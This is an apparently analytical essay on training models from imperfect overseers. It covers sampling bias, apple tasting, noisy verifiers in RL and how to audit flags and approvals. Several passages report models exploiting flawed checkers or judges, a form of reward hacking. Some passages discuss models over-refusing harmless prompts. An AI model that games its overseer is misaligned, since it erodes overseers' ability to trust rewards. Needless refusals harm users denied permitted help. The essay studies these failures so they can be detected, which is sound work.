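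*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) showed that a learner that repeats whatever has worked becomes biased against options that look worse at first than they really are, especially risky and unfamiliar ones. Slower or less precise learning reduces this bias, but the learner then persists longer with options that really are bad. The same tradeoff applies to the three-example rule. If the learner waited for nine examples and dropped a kind only when at least five had flags, it would lose 2 percent of harmless kinds at that point instead of 10.4 percent. But it would need nine examples of every bad kind, instead of three, before it could drop that kind.

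Training usually makes an answer rarer without ruling it out, so a theory about complete avoidance might not apply. Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even when the learner keeps sampling a disliked option, but less often. In one example, an option's payoffs vary randomly around an average of zero. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first two payoffs averaged above zero, but only once more if they averaged below. An initial average of +1 is expected to shrink to about +0.17 after the ten extra tries, while an initial average of −1 is expected to shrink only to about −0.67 after the one extra try. Across many learners, the mean of the final averages is therefore below zero, and about 59 percent of learners end up with a negative average.

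The same thing happens with verdicts. An overseer might flag 20 percent of answers of a harmless kind. If a learner collects ten more examples when neither of the first two is flagged, but only one more otherwise, its estimate of the flag rate will average 26 percent.

Denrell notes that the bias disappears as samples accumulate. A learner that uses Bayes' rule, and so allows for how little it has seen, isn't biased on average. But under the assumptions Denrell analyses, most such learners still end up underestimating the option.

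### What people do with beans

Fazio, Eiser and Shook tested the idea with a computer game in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004). Players saw one bean at a time and decided whether to eat it. The beans differed in shape and number of speckles, and each bean always added 10 points of energy or always took 10 away. Players learned a bean's effect only by eating it. After three rounds with 36 beans, 88 students correctly classified 77 percent of the bad beans but only 61 percent of the good ones.

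The gap between good and bad beans came from missing information, not from better memory for bad experiences. To check this, the researchers ran the game with 208 more students and told about half of them what each refused bean would have done. The gap disappeared in that group but remained in the group that learned only from eating.

A bean's effect never changed, so these players' mistakes weren't due to bad luck. They formed some wrong beliefs early on, which is easy when the beans look alike, and then avoided the beans whose effects could have corrected those beliefs.

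A later experiment comes closer to a mistaken flag. Students read a note, supposedly from a successful earlier player, saying that round beans with few speckles were good or that they were bad. For some students the note was false. Students wrongly told that the beans were good ate them, discovered the mistake, and by the fourth encounter were avoiding them as often as students who had been correctly warned. Students wrongly told that the beans were bad ate them less often from the start, and this had barely changed after 15 encounters.

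Players also tended to judge unfamiliar beans as bad, even when they had full information about the others. A policy might similarly extend a mistaken flag from one harmless answer to others that resemble it. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* describes a related problem, in which people form a lasting bias because they attend to only some of an object's features. A model that avoids every answer containing "kill" might never learn that the next words, "a Linux process", make the answer harmless.

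### Apple tasting

The computer scientists Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied the same problem mathematically in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (1992). In their setting, a learner sees a series of apples and must taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is discarding a good one, but the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it.

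The solution is to taste some apples that are probably rotten. Helmbold and colleagues showed how to convert a learner designed for full feedback into one that does this at random. According to Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, the expected number of mistakes over T apples is then at most

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

where M₊ is the largest number of rotten apples that the original learner would taste and M₋ is the largest number of good ones that it would discard. Suppose both are 5. With full feedback, the learner would make at most 10 mistakes however many apples it saw. With apple tasting, the limit is about 452 mistakes in 10,000 apples and 4,477 in a million. The limit keeps rising, but it falls as a share of all apples, from 4.5 percent to 0.45 percent. Only M₋ is multiplied by T, because wrongly discarding an apple is the mistake that the learner can't see.

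Raman and colleagues compare two cases. In the first, every kind of apple is good except one, so the learner can taste everything until it finds the bad kind, and it makes at most one mistake. In the second, every kind is bad except one, so the learner must keep tasting apples it expects to be rotten, and its mistakes grow with the square root of T. With full feedback, one mistake would be enough in both cases. So a learner makes far fewer mistakes finding a hidden flaw in a mostly good policy than finding a single good kind of answer among many bad ones.

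Raman and colleagues also showed that learning is still possible when the labels are noisy, a question Helmbold and colleagues had left open. This matters for training because tasting an apple there means getting a verdict from a fallible overseer. However, the result measures the learner's success against the labels, so if the overseer systematically labels a good kind of answer bad, a learner that agrees with it counts as correct.

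*Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses the method in practice. A classifier predicts whether a simple heuristic would disagree with an expert. The expert checks the cases where it predicts disagreement, plus a random sample of the others to find disagreements it missed. The researchers had to increase that sampling when some actions were much more common than others. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that a learner can succeed without random choice, but random choice is simple to add.

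### When a decision hides its own outcome

Missing feedback also makes it hard to tell how good a decision-maker is. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) discusses judges who decide whether to release defendants on bail. The court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. A judge who wrongly detains many people can therefore have an excellent record among those released.

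The paper proposes a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while another releases 80. Researchers can use a computer model to pick ten of the 90 defendants the lenient judge released and treat them as detained. They know what happened to the remaining 80, so they can compare the model's choices with those of the stricter judge.

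A developer could use the same approach for a classifier that blocks requests, by applying a stricter version to conversations that a more lenient version allowed. But contraction can't evaluate a rule more lenient than any already in use. If every version has blocked a certain virology question, the logs contain no answers to it and no outcomes. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this as a current problem for AI in courts, hospitals and banks, where the data for judging a new system come from the decisions the system is supposed to improve.

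### Does the same thing happen in model training?

No published experiment seems to have mistakenly flagged a good kind of answer, then stopped and measured whether the model returned to it. Egashira and colleagues came close when their checker flagged every answer in English and a model switched to Chinese. But the checker never stopped flagging English, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model would have switched back.

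*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small language models working as agents were more likely, not less, to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail, partly because they tend to copy text already in their context. The effect appeared in every model family tested, but it concerns what a model reads during a task, not how training changes the model.

The models that Zhu and colleagues trained on flags alone kept most of their original variety, while those trained on approvals alone lost much of it. A mistaken flag may therefore do most of its lasting damage when approvals of other answers keep making the flagged kind less likely. But the checker in those experiments was largely accurate, so they didn't test whether models recover from mistaken flags.

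In principle, several things can give a wrongly flagged answer another chance. The most basic is new sampling. Reinforcement learning keeps generating answers, so even one that has become rare can turn up again. If a careful answer about cleaning products has fallen to 0.1 percent of responses, it will appear in about one in every 125 groups of eight. Training repeatedly on an old file of complaints offers no such chance, because the same mistaken flag counts again on every pass. A reward model can cause the same problem even with new answers, since it may give each one the low score it learned from the original flag.

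Developers can also raise the sampling temperature, which makes the probabilities of the possible next tokens more even. If the model chooses between answering and refusing at its first token, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would increase the 0.1 percent chance of answering to about 3 percent, and the answer would appear in more than a fifth of groups. It would also make the rest of the answer more erratic, so the overseer might flag it for real mistakes.

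A little random exploration may not be enough to correct mistaken flags. In *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning*, Eiser, Fazio and colleagues (2003) had a small neural network play the bean game. When it got feedback on every bean, it learned to recognise all 18 good beans and all 18 bad ones. When it learned only from the beans it ate, it recognised all or nearly all of the bad ones but an average of only 12.6 good ones. Making it occasionally eat beans it classed as bad left that average unchanged. Giving it a strong push to eat even when it had plenty of energy removed the difference, but the network then often starved early on, and the researchers needed nine extra runs to get ten that survived.

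The researchers think occasional exploration failed because the network learned about groups of similar beans, so a few contrary examples didn't change its predictions. Language models also generalise across similar cases, but this network had only three units in its middle layer, so it is a weak guide to how they would behave.

The policy may learn nothing even when a good answer reappears and the overseer approves it. In the cleaning example, the overseer also approves every refusal, so an approved answer gains no advantage over the refusals in its group. New samples help only if the overseer gives the good answer a better verdict than whatever replaced it.

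User complaints can supply that difference, because a complaint about a needless refusal is a flag on the refusal. They work best when users can see that something is missing. A user will probably notice a refusal, but someone who receives a mediocre answer may not know that the model used to give a better one.

Benchmarks of harmless prompts can reveal that training has suppressed a good answer, even if the model no longer gives it. With a test like XSTest, researchers give the model harmless prompts and count the refusals. But someone has to think of the prompts first. A benchmark full of alarming words would catch a model that refuses to explain how to kill a process, but it might miss one that has stopped recommending a useful statistical method.

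### When repeated review doesn't help

The three-example calculation assumed that the overseer had a 60 percent chance of catching a bad kind of answer in each review. If the overseer has a blind spot, that chance can be much lower. Suppose it catches a certain subtle flaw only 10 percent of the time. The learner would then keep that kind of answer 97 percent of the time after three examples. With more reviews, it would almost never drop the answer and would become more confident in the wrong conclusion, because approvals would outnumber flags by about nine to one.

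Training can make this worse. An exploitable error, such as the one under the "python" rule, comes up for review more and more often, and the overseer approves it each time.

New samples don't correct systematic mistaken flags, because the overseer repeats the mistake on them. If an overseer flags every answer that mentions a drug dose, a thousand new answers about doses will produce a thousand new flags. The same overseer can correct a random mistake by judging the answer again, but correcting a systematic one requires an overseer that judges those answers differently.

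## Which verdicts should a second reviewer check?

Developers often have a better overseer than the one they use for training, such as an expert, a larger model or a fuller set of tests, but can use it on only some outputs. Which verdicts this second reviewer should check depends on how often approvals and disapprovals are wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Trusting disapproval more than approval seems to imply checking approvals, because those are the verdicts in doubt, but that may not be the best use of the reviewer's time.

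### Mistakes found per hundred checks

Take the overseer that approves 40 percent of bad outputs (a = 0.4) and flags 5 percent of good ones (f = 0.05), and suppose that the second reviewer never errs. By Bayes' rule, the reviewer would find these numbers of mistakes:

| Share of bad outputs (b) | Mistakes in 100 flags | Mistakes in 100 approvals | Check approvals if a missed flaw costs more than |
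|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 50 | 0.07 mistaken flags |
| 50% | 8 | 30 | 0.26 mistaken flags |
| 31% | 16 | 16 | 1 mistaken flag |
| 10% | 43 | 4.5 | 10 mistaken flags |
| 1% | 89 | 0.4 | 210 mistaken flags |

When half of the outputs are bad, the second reviewer should check approvals unless a mistaken flag is almost four times as harmful as a missed flaw. When 1 percent are bad, the reviewer would have to check about 236 approvals to find one flaw. That could still be worthwhile if the flaw might help someone build a weapon, but probably not if it is a wrong answer to a homework question.

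Reinforcement learning weights the mistakes differently. When errors are random, learning depends on J, which is calculated from the share of bad outputs mistakenly approved and the share of good outputs mistakenly flagged. If 1 percent of outputs are bad, correcting one mistaken approval raises J by 99 times as much as correcting one mistaken flag. In that case, checking 100 flags would raise J only about twice as much as checking 100 approvals.

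*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) analyses a cheap checker whose score gives the chance that an output is good. For each output, the developer can accept it, reject it or request an expensive check, and should choose the option with the lowest expected cost. The developer therefore accepts outputs with high scores, rejects those with low scores and requests the expensive check only for those in between.

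Suppose an expensive check costs 1, a missed flaw 20 and a mistaken rejection 4. With the same overseer, the expected costs are:

| Share of bad outputs and verdict | Accept | Reject | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, flagged | 18.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 50%, approved | 5.9 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 1%, flagged | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1 |
| 1%, approved | 0.1 | 4.0 | 1 |

The developer should check every approval when half of the outputs are bad, and every flag when 1 percent are.

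### Rechecking flags

It makes sense to recheck the rejections of programs that match answers against a key, because nearly all their approvals are right. In *TinyV*, Xu and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to recheck only the answers that such a program rejected. Half of its 159,000 training examples were correct answers, including some artificial ones in unusual forms, and half were wrong answers.

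Using this second checker during reinforcement learning raised the average score on four mathematics benchmarks by 2.6 points for one model and 2.8 points for another. It added about 6 percent to the cost of training. Most of the improvement came from a benchmark that the researchers had built from questions with hard-to-match answers. On the other three, the average rose by only 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. The researchers also trained on questions where the program was known to have rejected correct answers, so training on ordinary questions would probably bring a smaller benefit.

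Rechecking flags can only turn them into approvals, so it lowers f but may raise a. Gupta and Joshi note that the *TinyV* study doesn't report how often the small model approves wrong answers. This omission matters because a second checker can make the combined verdict worse. Suppose a second checker approves 10 percent of the wrong answers it sees and flags 10 percent of the right ones. The table shows J for two first overseers.

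| First overseer | No second check | Rechecking all flags | Rechecking all approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.4, f = 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| a = 0, f = 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

Each overseer improves only when the second reviewer checks its less reliable type of verdict, whether approval or disapproval. These figures hold only if the second reviewer is as accurate on the outputs the overseer misjudged as on the rest. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, the gains will be smaller.

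A developer can also recheck a sample of flags to estimate the error rate and then adjust training for it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a small language model to do this during training. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model rechecks about 10 percent of the answers that a rule-based program rejects.

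Suppose the program approves 600 of 1,000 answers and rejects 400. The small model rechecks 40 of the rejected answers and finds that 10 are correct, which suggests that about 100 of the 400 are correct. If every approval is right, there are 700 correct answers and f is 100/700, or about 14 percent. But if 200 of the approvals are wrong, there are 500 correct answers and f is 100/500, or 20 percent. So rechecking just the rejected answers is enough to estimate f only when approvals are known to be reliable.

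Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The first adjusts the rewards so that they average 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones, which requires both error rates. For the overseer with a = 0.4 and f = 0.05, the reward would be (1 − 0.4)/0.55 = 1.09 for an approval and −0.4/0.55 = −0.73 for a flag. The second correction reweights the training updates and requires only f. Gupta and Joshi note that developers must apply both corrections after GRPO has normalised the rewards, because normalisation would otherwise cancel them.

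In a test where mistaken flags depended on the answer's format, the score was 31.2 with the second correction and 20.4 without it. With real checkers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues used a similar method, after estimating both error rates from labelled examples, and improved mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points.

It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from knowing the error rates. Egashira and colleagues say that Cai and colleagues' correction effectively changes the learning rate, which fits the earlier finding that random errors only rescale the average training signal. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the second correction failed on wrong answer keys that matched the model's own mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi also found no test of either correction against mistaken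 approvals that a policy can exploit.

### Checking approvals or everything

A reviewer who sees only flagged answers will never see a mistaken approval that a model could learn to exploit. Egashira and colleagues tested a broader remedy on the arithmetic problems described earlier. On some training steps, they replaced the flawed checker with an accurate one, which judged every answer.

With the accurate checker used once every 10 steps, models learned the task late instead of plateauing. In the case that led to a collapse, that schedule only slowed the decline, and preventing the collapse took an accurate check every second step.

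Even then, the models usually kept producing the feature that fooled the flawed checker, while learning to combine it with correct reasoning. Once every answer had that feature, the flawed checker approved them all, so the models learned nothing from GRPO on those steps and learned only from the steps that used the accurate checker. A developer in this position would be paying for accurate checks on half of the steps and getting almost nothing from the other half.

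A small number of checks may achieve more if reviewers choose the outputs carefully. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models earned rewards for agreeing with the majority of their own answers. Supplying correct labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted the problems, but not when they chose them at random.

In GRPO, the rarer verdict in a group is often worth checking, because it has the largest effect on training. On a hard problem, a lone approval may well be wrong. If the policy solves the problem one time in a hundred, and the overseer approves 5 percent of incorrect answers and flags 5 percent of correct ones, about 84 percent of the overseer's approvals will be wrong.

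*MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown* (Budianu and Bejar) describes the same danger in Maximum Likelihood RL, a training method that gives rare successes extra weight. One mistaken approval on a hard prompt can receive the maximum weight. On easy prompts, the one verdict that differs from the rest is more likely to be a flag, and most flags may be mistaken when bad outputs are rare.

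When a checker keeps making the same error, repairing the checker usually takes less work than correcting its verdicts one at a time. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhang used 16 sample programs per task to predict which tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the expected mistaken approvals.

Language models that act as judges are harder to repair completely. In another study in the survey, researchers fine-tuned judges on text known to fool them. The average number of mistaken approvals during training fell from 655 to 42, and all eight collapses disappeared. But a new search found text that made the repaired judges approve wrong answers 9 to 31 percent of the time.

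### Why developers need random audits of both verdicts

Deciding what to check requires estimates of a and f, but targeted checks can make those estimates badly wrong. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an invented example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found disease |
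|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91 percent, and wrongly flagged 25 of 60 healthy patients, or 42 percent. But doctors had biopsied three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal scans. If the biopsied patients were typical of their groups, there would be about 67 cases among the patients with abnormal scans and 50 among the rest. The scan would then have caught 57 percent of all cases and wrongly flagged 9 percent of all healthy patients.

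Even the corrected catch rate is uncertain, because it depends on only five missed cases. A 95 percent confidence interval for 5 cases in 40 runs from about 4 to 27 percent, so the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 38 to 80 percent.

A developer should also use the same second reviewer for both verdicts. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a diagnostic test look more accurate than it is. SOLiD sends only flagged answers to experts, so its labels would create this problem if developers used them to measure the detector.

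Kiyani and colleagues' method usually accepts outputs with high scores and rejects those with low scores, but it sends a small random share of both to the expensive checker. Without these random checks, the cheap checker could start accepting nearly everything and the developer would have no evidence that it was wrong. The method uses the results to adjust its thresholds and gives more weight to checks that were less likely to happen, so a check with a one-in-twenty chance counts 20 times.

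In a test on Sudoku puzzles, a language model proposed one digit at a time. Checking every step with the stronger checker solved 44.2 percent of the puzzles and took 5.32 checks per puzzle. Using that checker selectively solved 43.1 percent with 2.87 checks, while the weaker checker alone solved 33.6 percent. The reduction in checks was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where selective checking solved 60 percent with 2 checks per problem and checking every step solved 63.5 percent with 2.8.

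These experiments used the checks to select answers, not to train a model. The method also controls only average error rates, so it could meet its target while making many mistakes on one subject, such as drug doses.

### How many outputs to audit

If the second reviewer finds no mistakes in a random sample, the developer can still calculate how common mistakes might be. Suppose a share e of approvals is wrong. A sample of n approvals will contain no mistakes with probability (1 − e)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper limit, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* writes as

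e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n unless the sample is small. The limit is about 3 percent with no mistakes in 100 approvals, and about 1 percent with none in 300.

That limit applies to the share of approvals that are wrong, which can be much lower than a, the share of bad outputs that the overseer approves. If 1 percent of outputs are bad, only 1 percent of approvals are wrong even for an overseer that approves everything. A clean audit of 300 approvals would barely rule out such an overseer. The overseer with a = 0.4 would get a clean result from the same audit about 28 percent of the time.

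Showing that a is below 10 percent would take about 2,800 clean approvals. The developer could instead plant 30 known flaws that are as hard to notice as the policy's own. If the overseer caught all 30, that would also show that a is below about 10 percent.

Developers need more checks when they want to correct a score for an imperfect judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard formula for this:

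share of good outputs = (share approved − a) / J

They also calculate how uncertainty in a and f affects the result. In one example, a is 0.3, f is 0.1 and the judge approves 30 percent of outputs. About 200 human-labelled outputs then give a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points. This example is unusually favourable because the estimated share of good outputs is zero, and the interval can't extend below zero. If the judge approved half of the outputs, an interval that narrow would require nearly 900 labels under the same variance formula, split equally between good and bad outputs. Labelling about three bad outputs for every good one would reduce the total to about 700, because the judge's rate of mistaken approvals is the larger source of uncertainty.

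The second reviewer should check outputs from the current policy, since error rates drift during training. When Egashira and colleagues used a checker that approved nearly correct sums, the mistaken approval rate rose to almost 100 percent by about step 50 of 500. An audit of any size before training would have missed this.

Small, frequent audits are good at catching such a change. If half of the approvals are now wrong, the chance that ten randomly chosen ones are all correct is about one in a thousand. A developer could check ten approvals every few steps and keep larger audits for estimating a and f precisely.

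### Choosing how to use the verdicts

If the audits suggest that mistakes are random and J is well above zero, a developer using reinforcement learning can give flags and approvals equal weight. Giving one verdict more weight would mostly act like changing the learning rate.

The error rates matter more when a developer trains a classifier or reward model on single verdicts. The developer can then use the rates to set separate weights for flags and approvals, as described earlier.

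Treating approvals as unlabeled makes sense if the audits find many wrong approvals but almost no wrong flags. The flagged outputs should also be typical of all bad outputs. The developer can test this by comparing the flagged outputs with the bad outputs the second reviewer found among the approvals.

If mistakes share a feature, the developer should send outputs with that feature to the second reviewer. Suppose an audit of 100 flags finds eight mistakes, seven of them on answers about drug doses. Rechecking only the flags on those answers would address most of the mistakes, while reducing the weight of every flag would weaken the correct ones and still penalise good answers about doses. If most of the wrong approvals begin with the same phrase, the developer should check every approval that begins with it and repair the overseer before training makes the phrase more common.
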